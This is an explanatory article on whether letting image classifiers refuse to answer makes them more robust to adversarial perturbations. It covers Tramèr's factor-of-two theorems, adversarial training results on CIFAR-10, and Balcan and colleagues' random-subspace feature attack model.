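# Does a Reject Option Make Adversarial Robustness Easier?

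## Robustness for a classifier that may refuse to answer

In machine learning, a classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list. A classifier with a reject option can also decline to give a label. *Randomized multi-class classification under system constraints* (2025) traces this idea to work by Chow in 1957. The usual motive is caution, as when a diagnostic program handles the easy cases and passes the hard ones to a doctor. The simplest rule is to refuse whenever the probability the classifier assigns to its top label falls below a threshold. A higher threshold means more refusals, so whoever sets it has to balance the rejection rate against the error rate, a trade-off that *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) describes.

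Since at least 2017, researchers have also proposed refusal as a defence against people who deliberately tamper with inputs. A self-driving car that declines to read a doctored road sign is usually in less danger than one that misreads it. Noticing that something is wrong with an input also seems easier than working out what the input originally was, though it is unclear whether it really is.

### Adversarial examples, and how to find them

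An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) looked for the change to an image that most increased a network's prediction error, and found that a hardly perceptible change was enough to make the network misclassify the image. The same change could also fool a second network trained on different images. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) claims that this weakness affects most networks of a standard design for image recognition.

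Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a simple account of why tiny changes do so much damage. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of its n input numbers by a weight and adds up the results, and an adversary may change each input by at most ε. The most harmful change adds ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracts ε wherever it is negative. This moves the total by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight, so the shift grows with n even though ε stays fixed. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard test set of 32×32 colour images, consists of 3,072 numbers. With ε = 8/255, about 3% of the range of a pixel value, the total can move by roughly 96m.

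*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* shows why a plain confidence threshold is a poor defence. One of the paper's networks, trained on handwritten digits, misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, and its average confidence in those wrong answers was 97.6%. A rule that refuses only low-confidence answers would have let most of them through.

Researchers usually define a slight change to an input x by choosing a distance d and a perturbation radius ε. The adversary may then replace x with any x′ that satisfies d(x, x′) ≤ ε. These allowed replacements form the perturbation ball around x. For images, the most common distance is ℓ∞, the largest change to any single pixel value.

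Inside the ball the adversary wants the point where the network's loss is highest. (The loss is the number that training pushes down, and it is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability.) The standard search is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It begins at a random point of the ball and repeats one update:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + a \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

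Here θ denotes the network's parameters, y the correct label and L the loss. The gradient shows, for each pixel, whether raising its value would increase the loss. The update moves every pixel by a small step a in the direction that increases the loss, and the projection Π then brings any pixel that is more than ε from its original value back within that limit. Training typically uses ten such steps.

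PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst point in the ball. To test whether it does in practice, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of five test images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers, and they conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. This is decent evidence for the networks they tried, but not a proof, and an attack may fail against a new kind of defence only because it is a bad fit.

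Adversarial training turns the attack into a way of building networks. At each step the trainer runs PGD on the current batch of images and updates the network on the altered versions, still paired with their correct labels. As an optimisation problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{d(x,x') \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x', y) \Big]$$

Mądry and colleagues reached 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against the strongest attacks in their test suite. Accuracy has improved slowly since then. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the most robust CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench, the public leaderboard, reaches 75.28% accuracy under a standard set of four attacks at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, and 93.6% on unaltered images. The best networks trained without regard to attacks reach 99.5% on unaltered images.

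Scale alone probably won't close the gap. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) fitted curves to many training runs and predicted that robust accuracy would plateau near 90%. In a small test, people shown the attacked images did about as well, because the attack had changed what the picture showed in roughly a tenth of cases. For those images, the original label is arguably the wrong answer, and refusing would be sensible.

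### Robust risk, with and without refusals

A plain classifier must label every input. A rejecting classifier outputs either a label or a refusal, written ⊥. Other names for it are detector, selective classifier and classifier with abstention.

The usual measure of failure for a plain classifier f is its robust risk at radius ε. It is the probability that a random input x, with correct label y, has at least one point in its perturbation ball that f does not label y:

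$$R_\varepsilon(f) = \Pr_{(x,y)}\big[\, \exists\, x' : d(x,x') \le \varepsilon \ \text{and}\ f(x') \ne y \,\big]$$

The ball includes x itself, so a mistake on an unaltered input counts too. Under this formula, every refusal by a rejecting classifier is an error.

Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, uses a second measure that gives credit for refusing altered inputs. It is the robust risk with rejection:

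$$R^{\mathrm{rej}}_\varepsilon(f) = \Pr_{(x,y)}\big[\, f(x) \ne y \ \ \text{or}\ \ \exists\, x' : d(x,x') \le \varepsilon \ \text{and}\ f(x') \notin \{y, \bot\} \,\big]$$

The second half of the condition is lenient because it lets f either answer y or refuse anywhere in the ball. An attacker therefore has to find a point that f both mislabels and accepts, and these points form a smaller set than all the points f mislabels.

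The first half, f(x) ≠ y, concerns the clean (unperturbed) input, where a refusal is as bad as a wrong label. Tramèr includes this requirement to rule out a function that answers ⊥ to everything. Such a function never gives a wrong label, so without the requirement its risk would be zero at every radius instead of 1. Similarly, a classifier that refuses 5% of clean inputs has a robust risk with rejection of at least 5%, even if it never mislabels anything under any attack.

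The two formulas give the same number for a classifier that never refuses. A plain classifier is a rejecting classifier that never uses its extra output, so at any given radius the best rejecting classifier does at least as well as the best plain one. The advantage can be large, as a very small example shows.

### Two points on a line

Suppose inputs are numbers and only two occur naturally, −1 with the label "minus" and +1 with the label "plus", each half of the time. An adversary with radius ε can move an input by at most ε in either direction.

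The plain classifier has its threshold at 0 and labels negative numbers "minus" and all others "plus". If ε is below 1, the adversary can't push −1 as far as 0 or +1 below 0, so every reachable point keeps its correct label and the robust risk is zero.

This breaks down at ε = 1, wherever the threshold is placed. An adversary can now move inputs from either class to 0. A plain classifier must give 0 some label, and either label is wrong for one of the two classes, so its robust risk is at least 1/2.

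Suppose a rejecting classifier labels −1 "minus" and +1 "plus" and refuses every other number. It labels both clean inputs correctly. If the adversary moves −1 anywhere short of +1, the classifier refuses, which the formula does not count as an error. The classifier's robust risk with rejection is therefore zero for every ε below 2. At ε = 2 the adversary can move −1 to +1. The classifier has to label +1 "plus" to get the clean input right, so it mislabels the moved input.

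The lowest risk that any classifier of each kind can reach is as follows.

| Perturbation radius | Plain classifier: robust risk | Rejecting classifier: robust risk with rejection |
|---|---|---|
| ε < 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 ≤ ε < 2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| ε ≥ 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Rejection doubles the perturbation radius that a classifier can withstand. A classifier without a reject option must assign every point between two classes to one of them, so it can withstand perturbations of at most half the distance between the classes. With a reject option, it can refuse to answer on all the points in between, and an adversary then has to move an input the whole distance to cause an error.

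The same result holds if each class fills a region instead of a single point. If the regions lie a distance 2 apart, a plain classifier that assigns each input to the nearer region is robust to perturbations smaller than 1, and a classifier that accepts only inputs inside the two regions is robust to perturbations smaller than 2. But the example assumes that the defender knows exactly where the natural inputs lie. That is trivial when the inputs are two numbers, but it is most of the difficulty with photographs, because a classifier that accepted only the images it had already seen would refuse nearly every new clean image and be penalized for each refusal.

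The rejecting classifier in the example refuses −0.999 just as it refuses 0, so an adversary who can move inputs by any amount, however small, can stop it from ever answering, yet the formula treats this as a perfect defence.

### Is the doubling all that rejection offers?

Tramèr proves that anyone who has a rejecting classifier that is robust at radius ε can construct from it a slow plain classifier that is robust at ε/2. Computing time aside, this makes two invented claims about CIFAR-10 equivalent: that defence A, a plain classifier, has 90% robust accuracy at a radius of 4/255, and that defence B, which may refuse to answer, has 90% at 8/255. Yet most researchers would distrust the claim for A at once, because the best plain classifier trained without extra data managed about 79% at 4/255 when he wrote, while B sounds like respectable work on an easier problem.

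Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of Robustness of Non-Lipschitz Networks*, reach a very different conclusion about attacks in feature space, the space of internal vectors that a network computes from its inputs and its last layer uses to classify them. A small change to an input can cause a large movement in this space. In their model of such movements, every classifier that must label every input is provably vulnerable, but one that may abstain can defeat the attack.

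Theorists of sequential prediction offer a further argument for refusal. In their setting, inputs arrive one at a time and an adversary adds its own inputs to the stream. They hold that the option to abstain changes what a learner can achieve at all, which is a much bigger claim than a factor of two. *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (2026) is a recent addition to this area.

Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) argue in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* that the result depends on how refusals are penalized. They give the example of a car that refuses to read a slightly altered speed-limit sign. The car may not know what to do next, and a person may have to step in. They therefore propose a stratified robust risk, under which refusing a small perturbation is an error and refusing a large one is not. Under this measure, the classifier that accepts only −1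 and +1 is useless rather than perfect.

These positions conflict less than they seem to, since they rest on different assumptions, and much of the dispute is over which are realistic. Tramèr's construction needs the distance metric and the radius in advance, and real attackers need not keep to either. It also ignores running time, so there could still be a robustness gap between rejecting and plain classifiers that have to answer quickly. Certified robustness, where a proof covers every point in the ball, allows a comparison that doesn't depend on the strength of the attacks tried. Published detectors mostly lack such proofs, and many have failed against adaptive attacks, which are designed with full knowledge of the refusal rule. Researchers also dispute how much an adversarially trained classifier gains when it may refuse, and whether refusing inputs that look improbable catches adversarial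 examples or merely unusual ones.

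## The case that rejection is worth at most a factor of two

In the two-point example, the reject option doubles the radius that a classifier can withstand. Tramèr proves that no data set allows more than a doubling, provided that the distance is a metric. A metric is the same in both directions and obeys the triangle inequality, so a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route. To prove the bound, Tramèr converts any rejecting classifier into a plain one and shows that the plain classifier fails only on inputs where the rejecting classifier already failed.

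### From a rejecting classifier to a plain one

Let g be a classifier that can reject inputs. Let α be its clean risk, the probability that it mislabels or rejects an unperturbed input, and let β be its robust risk with rejection at radius ε. Tramèr's Theorem 4, called the halving theorem here, states that g can be converted into a classifier f that never rejects, with clean risk at most α and robust risk at most β at radius ε/2.

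To label an input z, which an adversary may have altered, f works as follows:

1. Run g on z. If g gives a label, output that label.
2. If g refuses z, look for a point within ε/2 of z that g accepts, and output g's label for that point.
3. If g refuses every point within ε/2 of z, output a label at random.

On clean inputs, f returns g's label whenever g answers. So f can be wrong only where g mislabels or refuses, and its clean risk is at most α.

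For the robust risk, suppose f fails on an input x with correct label y. Then f gives a wrong label to some z within ε/2 of x. If that label came from step 1, g itself mislabelled z, and since z is within ε of x, g fails on x too.

If it came from step 2, g refused z but gave the wrong label to some other point z′ within ε/2 of z. By the triangle inequality,

$$d(x,z') \le d(x,z) + d(z,z') \le \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2} + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2} = \varepsilon .$$

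An adversary with radius ε could have moved x straight to z′ and fooled g, so again g fails on x.

If the label came from step 3, g rejected every point within ε/2 of z, including x. Rejecting a clean input like x is an error under robust risk with rejection. So whenever f fails on x, g also fails on x, and f can't fail more often than g.

The last case depends on the penalty for refusing clean inputs. Without it, a g that refuses everything would count as perfect, and the f built from it would only guess.

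On the line, suppose the rejecting classifier accepts only −1 and +1, and ε = 1.8. The plain classifier searches within 0.9 of its input for an accepted point. An adversary with a radius of 0.9 can move −1 as far as −0.1. The rejecting classifier rejects −0.1, but the search from there covers −1 to 0.8, where the only accepted point is −1, so the plain classifier answers "minus". The search would find no accepted point from an input at 0, but the adversary cannot reach 0 from −1 or +1.

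In step 2, f can use any accepted point, because if g is robust on x, it gives the label y to every point it accepts within ε of x. Finding one can still be very hard. Tramèr describes the search as an intractable optimisation problem when g is a neural network. Brute force is infeasible too, because at ε/2 = 4/255 each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to nine values, which makes up to about 10^2931 candidate images.

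### From a plain classifier to a rejecting one

Tramèr's Theorem 5 proves the converse. It starts with a plain classifier f that has robust risk β at radius ε/2 and constructs a rejecting classifier g. Given an input z, g runs f on z and then searches the ball of radius ε/2 around z for a point that f labels differently. If g finds such a point, it rejects z, and otherwise it outputs f's label. With this consistency check, g has a robust risk with rejection of at most β at radius ε, double the radius for f.

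Suppose f is robust at ε/2 on an input x with correct label y. Then f labels every point within ε/2 of x as y, so the check on x finds no disagreement and g answers y. Now let the adversary move x to some z at distance up to ε. The midpoint between x and z lies within ε/2 of both, so f labels it y. If g accepts z, then f gives the same label to every point within ε/2 of z, including the midpoint, and that label must be y. Therefore g either rejects z or answers correctly.

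On the line, f can be the classifier with its threshold at 0, which is robust at radius 0.9. The consistency check rejects every number from −0.9 up to 0.9 and accepts the rest. An adversary with a radius of 1.8 can move −1 no further than 0.8, which g rejects.

The two theorems differ in their effect on clean accuracy. The halving theorem never lowers it, but the consistency check can lower it a lot, because it also rejects clean inputs that f labels correctly but that lie too near a boundary. Suppose one input in ten falls at 0.5 and has the label "plus". The threshold classifier labels every clean input correctly, but its robust accuracy at 0.9 is 90%, since an adversary can move 0.5 to −0.4. The consistency check rejects 0.5, so the rejecting classifier's clean accuracy is also 90%. In general, the clean accuracy of g equals the robust accuracy of f.

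This lowers accuracy considerably on photographs. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar et al., 2018) trained CIFAR-10 networks adversarially at several radii and tested each at its training radius. We can use its results to estimate how well a perfect consistency check would perform.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network trained at 8/255 | 79.57% | 41.93% |
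| Network trained at 4/255, with a perfect consistency check at 4/255 | 57.79% | 57.79% (refusals of altered images allowed) |

The check would raise robust accuracy by 16 points and lower clean accuracy by 22. Without the check, the network trained at 4/255 labels 86.54% of clean images correctly, so the check would refuse at least 28.75% of all clean images. Both robust accuracies were measured with attacks, not proved, so the true values may be lower. Doubling the radius is a real gain, but a classifier that does it this way refuses many ordinary photographs.

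As with the halving theorem, the search is the slow part. Tramèr points out that a network with certified robustness can make it unnecessary by providing a proof that the label is constant near z. Such proofs sometimes fail even where the network is robust, so the classifier rejects more inputs than necessary.

### Distances without midpoints

Tramèr states both theorems for an arbitrary metric. This is right for the halving theorem, whose proof needs only the triangle inequality. The proof of the doubling theorem also needs a midpoint between two points. Under any norm, including ℓ∞, their average is a midpoint, but a space with an arbitrary metric may not contain one.

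In the metric where any two different points are at distance 1, an adversary with radius 1/2 can't change any input, so a plain classifier that labels all clean inputs correctly has zero robust risk at that radius. The doubling theorem would then give a rejecting classifier with zero risk at radius 1, but the consistency check doesn't produce one. The ball of radius 1/2 around an input contains only that input, so the check never finds a disagreement and g never rejects.

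No other rejecting classifier does better. At radius 1 the adversary can replace any input with any other. If the classifier correctly labels at least one input from each of two classes, the adversary can make it mislabel every input. If it never labels any input of some class correctly, it fails on that whole class. With two equally common classes, its risk is at least 1/2 either way. So in this metric, classifiers break down at radius 1 with or without a reject option.

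The limit of a factor of two therefore holds in every metric, but whether a defender can reach it depends on the metric. This makes little difference for images. Stored images have 256 brightness levels, and two levels that differ by an odd number have no level halfway between them. Even so, a classifier that is robust to changes of k levels still gives a rejecting classifier that is robust to changes of 2k levels, because two steps of at most k can connect any two levels at most 2k apart. Only odd radii lose a level.

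### The same factor in error-correcting codes

Tramèr compares the halving theorem to a standard fact about codes for noisy channels. Suppose a sender transmits 000 for "no" and 111 for "yes". If noise flips one or two of the three bits, the receiver gets a string that is neither message, such as 010 or 110, and knows that an error has happened, so the code can detect up to two errors. If the receiver can't ask for the message again, the best way to recover it is to pick the nearer of 000 and 111. If the sender transmitted 000, this works after one flip, since 010 is closer to 000, but fails after two, since 110 is closer to 111, so the code can correct only one error.

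Any code that detects k errors has legal messages that differ from each other in at least k+1 places. A message with up to k/2 errors is therefore closer to the original than to any other legal message, so the code can correct k/2 errors, rounded down. In the analogy, clean inputs are legal messages, perturbations are flipped bits, refusing an input is detecting an error, and step 2 of the recipe for f is the decoder.

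The comparison is looser in some respects. Engineers choose legal messages that are far apart, whereas nobody chooses how far photographs of cats are from photographs of dogs. The receiver also has a list of legal messages, while f can only use g to check whether a given point is accepted. But f has an easier task than a decoder, because it only has to find a point with the right label, not recover the original image.

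### Which impossibility results carry over

The halving theorem also extends impossibility results from plain classifiers to rejecting ones. If no plain classifier, however slow, can achieve a given robust risk at radius ε, then no rejecting classifier can achieve it at radius 2ε, because the theorem's construction would convert that rejecting classifier into a plain one that achieves the same risk at ε.

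Tsipras and colleagues supply one such result. In their model the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature of an input equals y with probability p, say 95%. Each of d further features is a normal random number with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is tiny, around 3/√d. Each of these is nearly useless by itself, but their average predicts the label more than 99% of the time. An adversary who may change every feature by 2η can shift the means from ηy to −ηy, after which the weak features point to the wrong class. Tsipras and colleagues prove that any plain classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most

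$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

at radius 2η. With p = 0.95, a classifier that is 99% accurate on clean inputs can be at most 19% accurate under attack. This holds even with unlimited training data.

By the halving theorem, the same limit applies to rejecting classifiers at radius 4η. Tramèr draws this corollary but prints the radius for rejecting classifiers as ε/2, when by the theorem it should be 2ε. The two-point example shows that the printed version is false, because no plain classifier in that example gets below a risk of 1/2 at radius 1, but a rejecting classifier has zero risk at radius 1/2.

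In this particular model one can do better than the reduction, because the proof by Tsipras and colleagues survives the reject option with no loss of radius. Split the clean inputs into those with a misleading first feature and those with a truthful one. Let a be the classifier's error rate on the misleading group and b its error rate on the truthful group, with refusals counted as errors. The clean error is then (1−p)a + pb, which is at most δ. Now shift the weak features of an input with a truthful first feature by 2η. The result looks exactly like a clean input of the opposite class with a misleading first feature. The classifier avoids a wrong label on it only if it mislabels or refuses that kind of clean input, which happens with probability a. By the same reasoning, the classifier avoids a wrong label on the other altered inputs with probability b. Its robust accuracy with rejection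 is therefore at most

$$p\,a + (1-p)\,b \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\big[(1-p)\,a + p\,b\big] \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta ,$$

where the first inequality uses p ≥ 1/2. This is the plain classifier's limit at the plain classifier's radius of 2η. Whatever refusals save on altered inputs, they cost on clean inputs of the other class, because the two look the same.

The other result concerns the amount of training data. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, study two classes that each form a round Gaussian cloud in d dimensions. They choose the spread of the clouds so that a single labelled example is enough to learn a classifier with a 1% error on clean inputs. For robustness at an ℓ∞ radius of ε, they prove that a learner needs more than about

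$$c\,\frac{\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}}{\log d}$$

examples, where c is a constant. With fewer, the expected robust risk of whatever it learns is almost 1/2, as bad as always giving the same answer. The bound covers every learning algorithm regardless of running time, and an upper bound matches it except for the logarithm.

f is built from g without changing it or using more training examples, so the bound also applies to rejecting classifiers. A rejecting classifier that is robust at radius ε yields a plain classifier that is robust at ε/2, and putting ε/2 into the formula divides the required number of examples by four. That number still grows with √d. Tramèr adds that a trade-off between robustness to different types of perturbation, which he proved earlier with Boneh, carries over in the same way.

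The two theorems don't extend computational hardness results from plain classifiers to rejecting ones. Some researchers have used cryptography to construct artificial data on which a robust classifier exists but no fast algorithm can learn one. A fast rejecting classifier for such data would give only a slow plain classifier, which is consistent with that hardness result. The theorems therefore don't rule out a gap between fast rejecting classifiers and fast plain ones.

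### Is data or computation the bottleneck?

The practical importance of the halving theorem depends on whether a slow classifier could be far more robust than any fast one. If it could, a strong rejecting classifier would imply nothing remarkable, because we already know that robust classifiers exist. People, for example, easily recognise slightly altered photographs.

Tramèr argues that nobody knows how to turn extra computation into robustness, and that the limiting factor seems to be data. In the Gaussian model, for example, no amount of computation makes up for missing examples. On CIFAR-10, Schmidt and colleagues found that an adversarially trained network can fit its training images perfectly even under attack and still reach only 47% robust accuracy on new images, so the problem was generalisation. Tramèr also notes that the classifier f in his construction uses its extra computation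 only at inference, so it should be weaker than one that also had unlimited computation for training.

This gives a test for published claims. If a rejecting classifier's reported accuracy at ε implies a plain classifier far more accurate at ε/2 than the best known one, either its inventors have unknowingly made a breakthrough in plain classification or the reported accuracy is wrong. Tramèr thinks the second is usually more likely, and 12 of the 14 published detectors he examined failed the test.

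The detector in *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) raises the robust accuracy of one adversarially trained network from 55.88% to 83.08% under an adaptive attack. If the radius is the usual 8/255, the halving theorem implies that a plain classifier exists with about 83% robust accuracy at 4/255. This is plausible, because the RobustBench leader's accuracy at 4/255 must lie between its 75.28% at 8/255 and its 93.6% on clean images. The detector also raises another network's robust accuracy from 6.84% to 77.44%. That result deserves more suspicion, because the detector would be supplying nearly all of the robustness. Both results would look weaker if they leave out refusals of clean images.

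The premise that data is the bottleneck has become weaker, though. Schmidt and colleagues also describe a second model, with inputs made of +1s and −1s, in which rounding every altered number back to +1 or −1 removes the need for extra examples. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) cites a proof that a larger training set can even widen the gap between a robust model and a standard one.

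A stronger challenge comes from Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*. They ask how many examples a learner needs if it has to cope with every possible data distribution. The answer depends on the VC dimension v of the family of classifiers, which is the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. If some classifier in the family has zero robust risk, then

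$$O\!\left(\frac{v+\log(1/\delta)}{\tau}\right)$$

examples are enough to get a robust risk of at most τ with probability 1 − δ. This is the same as for ordinary learning without an adversary, up to a constant factor, and it holds for any set of allowed perturbations. Hanneke and Shaeiri note that Montasser obtained this bound independently and slightly earlier. Previous bounds could grow exponentially with v.

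The Gaussian model doesn't contradict this. Linear classifiers in d dimensions have a VC dimension of about d, so the worst distributions require a number of examples proportional to d, with or without an adversary. The Gaussian clouds are unusually easy for ordinary learning, which needs one example. Robust learning needs about √d, which is still below d. An adversary can make an easy distribution much harder to learn, but not harder than the hardest distributions are without an adversary.

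Tramèr's argument depends on how the new learner works. It keeps each training example with probability 1/2, trains a classifier to have the fewest robust errors on the examples it kept, and repeats this for many random subsets. The final classifier is a majority vote of these classifiers. The exact version uses all 2^m subsets of m examples. A version that samples subsets uses fewer, but the number can still be exponential in v, and Montasser proved that some families require this many rounds of training no matter how many examples are available. Training a single such classifier is an idealised form of adversarial training, and it can fail altogether on problems where the vote succeeds.

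So there is now a proven way to use computation to gain robustness, at least in theory and at training time. Hanneke and Shaeiri leave open whether a vote among adversarially trained networks would generalise better in practice. Until someone shows that it does, Tramèr's test seems a sensible way to decide which claims to distrust, though it can't refute any of them.

Some theory also supports extra computation at answering time, which his recipe uses. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) constructs tasks on which a defender who computes after seeing the input provably beats every defender who publishes a fixed model in advance. The proof relies on cryptographic assumptions, and the tasks are generative, where a question can have many valid answers. The paper proves no such advantage for classification.

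### Rejection combined with a look at the test inputs

In a talk on the theorems, Tramèr listed detection as one of four easier versions of robust classification. Another was transduction, in which the learner receives the unlabelled test inputs, possibly already altered, before it chooses a classifier. *Two Heads are Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2023) combines detection and transduction using the consistency check.

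Their learner looks for a classifier h that is stable near the test inputs and labels the training examples correctly even when an adversary moves them by up to ε/3. It then adds a consistency check of radius ε/3. Suppose the adversary has moved a clean input x to z, at distance ε, and h gives the correct label to everything within ε/3 of the point one third of the way from x to z. That includes the point two thirds of the way along, which is also within ε/3 of z. If the check accepts z, then h gives z the same label as that point, which is the correct label.

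The guarantee requires that some classifier in the family has zero robust risk at 2ε/3. Ordinary robust learning requires this at ε, and the earlier theory of transduction without rejection required it at 2ε. But, as Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge, the learner sees z but not x, so it doesn't know where the one-third point is. It has to require stability everywhere that point could be, and may find no classifier that qualifies.

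The main advantage of the 2023 result was the number of examples it needed, which grew linearly with the VC dimension, whereas the known bounds for rejection alone grew exponentially. The 2026 result removes most of that advantage. If some classifier in the family has zero robust risk at ε/2, the voting learner finds a plain classifier with low robust risk at ε/2 from a linear number of examples. A consistency check then turns it into a rejecting classifier with the same low risk at ε. This approach assumes less than the 2ε/3 condition and doesn't use the test inputs. Both methods are far too slow to run on real networks.

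The practical algorithm that Palumbo and colleagues derived from their theory reached 73.9% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with refusals allowed, against 66.6% for the best plain classifier they compare it with. Tramèr's theorem would suggest comparing it instead with the best plain classifier at 4/255, which reached about 79%, but the theorem applies to a fixed function that can be queried at other points. Their classifier is transductive, so it may change when the test inputs change, and the theorem is therefore not evidence for or against the 73.9%.

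## The case that rejection can be decisive when features are attacked

The halving theorem measures an attack by how far it moves the input, but a tiny movement of the input can become a very large one in feature space. A function is Lipschitz if there is a constant L such that moving its input by any distance d moves its output by at most L·d. Trained networks usually have such a constant, but it can be so large that the bound rules out almost nothing, and in that loose sense they are non-Lipschitz.

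In *On the Power of Abstention and Data-Driven Decision Making for Adversarial Robustness*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2020) asked whether an adversary can always defeat a network with this weakness. A revised version appeared in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2023 as *An Analysis of Robustness of Non-Lipschitz Networks*. Their argument for abstaining assumes that the adversary can't choose the direction in which the features move.

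### The random-subspace model

Let F be the part of a trained network before its last layer. F maps an input of n₁ numbers to a feature vector of n₂ numbers. For each input x, let S be a uniformly random n₃-dimensional subspace of the feature space. The adversary may add any vector in S to F(x), however long. If n₃ = 1, the adversary can move F(x) anywhere on a random line through it, and if n₃ = 2, anywhere on a random plane through it. The correct label stays the same because the move represents a change to the image that nobody would notice.

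The adversary sees S, the network, the input, its label and the defence before choosing a point. This makes it stronger than the adversary in smoothed analysis, an older way of combining chance with worst cases, where the adversary chooses first and random noise then perturbs that choice.

Balcan and colleagues construct a function that behaves almost exactly like this. Suppose clean inputs always have whole-number coordinates and the adversary can move them by at most 1/4 in ordinary (Euclidean) distance. Let frac(x) be the difference between x and the nearest whole-number point, and let

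$$F(x) = x + \langle w, \mathrm{frac}(x)\rangle\, w ,$$

where w is a long random vector, different for each whole-number point. On clean inputs frac(x) is zero, so F leaves them where they are. But if w has length 100 and the adversary moves x by 1/4 in the direction of w, the inner product is 25 and the features move by about 2,500. The direction is always that of w, which the adversary can't choose.

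### Why a classifier that must answer loses

The impossibility theorem applies to every classifier that divides the whole feature space among two or more classes, every data distribution and every small δ > 0. For at least a 1 − δ share of the examples in at least one class y*, an adversary moving along a single random direction can reach a wrong label with probability at least 1/2 − δ.

The proof compares volumes. Let ρ be a distance such that, in every class, at least a share 1 − δ of the feature vectors lie within ρ of the origin. Take a ball around the origin with a radius R large enough that, when the ball is shifted by ρ, the old and new positions overlap in at least 1 − δ of its volume. A plain classifier has to label every point of the ball, so the classes' shares of its volume add up to 1, and at least one class, y*, fills no more than half of it.

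Suppose an input x from y* has a feature vector within ρ of the origin, and let z be a random point in the ball of radius R centred on F(x). At least half of the original ball has a label other than y*, and the two balls almost coincide, so z has a wrong label with probability at least 1/2 − δ. Since the ball is round, the direction from F(x) to z is uniformly random, like the adversary's direction. The adversary's direction therefore contains a point with a wrong label with at least this probability.

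The argument holds for a boundary of any shape. A defender can bend the boundary around one class to protect it, but this leaves the other class with less space and makes that class easier to attack.

The proof gives a stronger result than the theorem. If a class fills a share v of the ball, the adversary succeeds against that class with probability at least about 1 − v. The shares add up to 1, so with K equally common classes the adversary's average success rate is at least about 1 − 1/K. That is 50% for two classes and 90% for the ten classes of CIFAR-10, so the classifier does no better than guessing.

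The moves in this proof are enormous, though. The 2020 version sets R = ρ√n₂/δ, so with 512 features and δ = 1%, the adversary may have to move a feature vector more than 2,000 times as far as the data extend from the origin. A smaller move may often be enough, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. Balcan and colleagues acknowledge that a real network limits how far features can move. If that limit were less than half the distance between the classes, a classifier without a reject option could withstand the attack.

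The random direction matters too. Suppose there are three features, all "plus" examples lie at (1, 1, 1), all "minus" examples lie at (−1, −1, −1), and the adversary may change any one feature by any amount. An attacked "plus" example still has at least two features equal to 1, and an attacked "minus" example still has at least two equal to −1. No point meets both conditions, so a plain classifier can label every attacked example correctly. An adversary with a random direction changes all three features at once, so this defence fails.

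### How refusing stops the same adversary

The defence stores the feature vectors of m training examples. To label an input, it finds the nearest stored vector and gives that example's label if the distance is below a threshold τ. Otherwise it refuses. With an infinite threshold, it never refuses and is the ordinary nearest-neighbour classifier. Refusing inputs far from the training data is a common idea, but there is a theorem about this version.

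Moving a long way no longer helps the adversary, because most of feature space is far from every stored vector and the rule rejects points there. To cause an error, the adversary has to come within τ of a stored vector from another class. Suppose one such vector is at distance D from F(x), and the adversary can move only along a random line through F(x). The line passes within τ of the vector only if it lies in a narrow cone around the direction to that vector, which has probability at most (τ/D)^(n₂ − 1). Summing these probabilities over all stored vectors bounds the adversary's chance of success.

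For subspaces of any dimension, the bound on the robust error at x is

$$m\left(\frac{c\,\tau}{r\sqrt{1-n_3/n_2}}\right)^{n_2-n_3} + m\,c_0^{\,n_2-n_3} .$$

Here r is the distance from F(x) to the nearest stored vector of another class, c is a positive constant and c₀ is a constant between 0 and 1. The theorem does not give values for c or c₀, and it assumes that τ is much smaller than r√(1 − n₃/n₂). The square root appears because an adversary who controls more dimensions can cancel more of the distance to a target. If the adversary controls 128 of 512 dimensions, typically √0.75 of r, or about 87%, remains. The second term, which the 2020 version leaves out of its formula, covers the small chance that much less remains.

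For a single random line the bound is simply m(τ/r)^(n₂−1), and it holds for any τ up to r. Take the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and let τ be 0.9r, which is not a generous margin. With 512 features the bound is

$$50{,}000 \times 0.9^{511} \approx 2\times 10^{-19} .$$

With 10 features the bound is 50,000 × 0.9⁹, or about 19,000, which is vacuous because no probability can exceed 1. At this ratio the bound first drops below 1 at 104 features. The adversary's actual chance of success with 10 features is also high, because a random line in ten dimensions comes within 0.9r of any given vector at distance r about 18% of the time, and there may be many such vectors.

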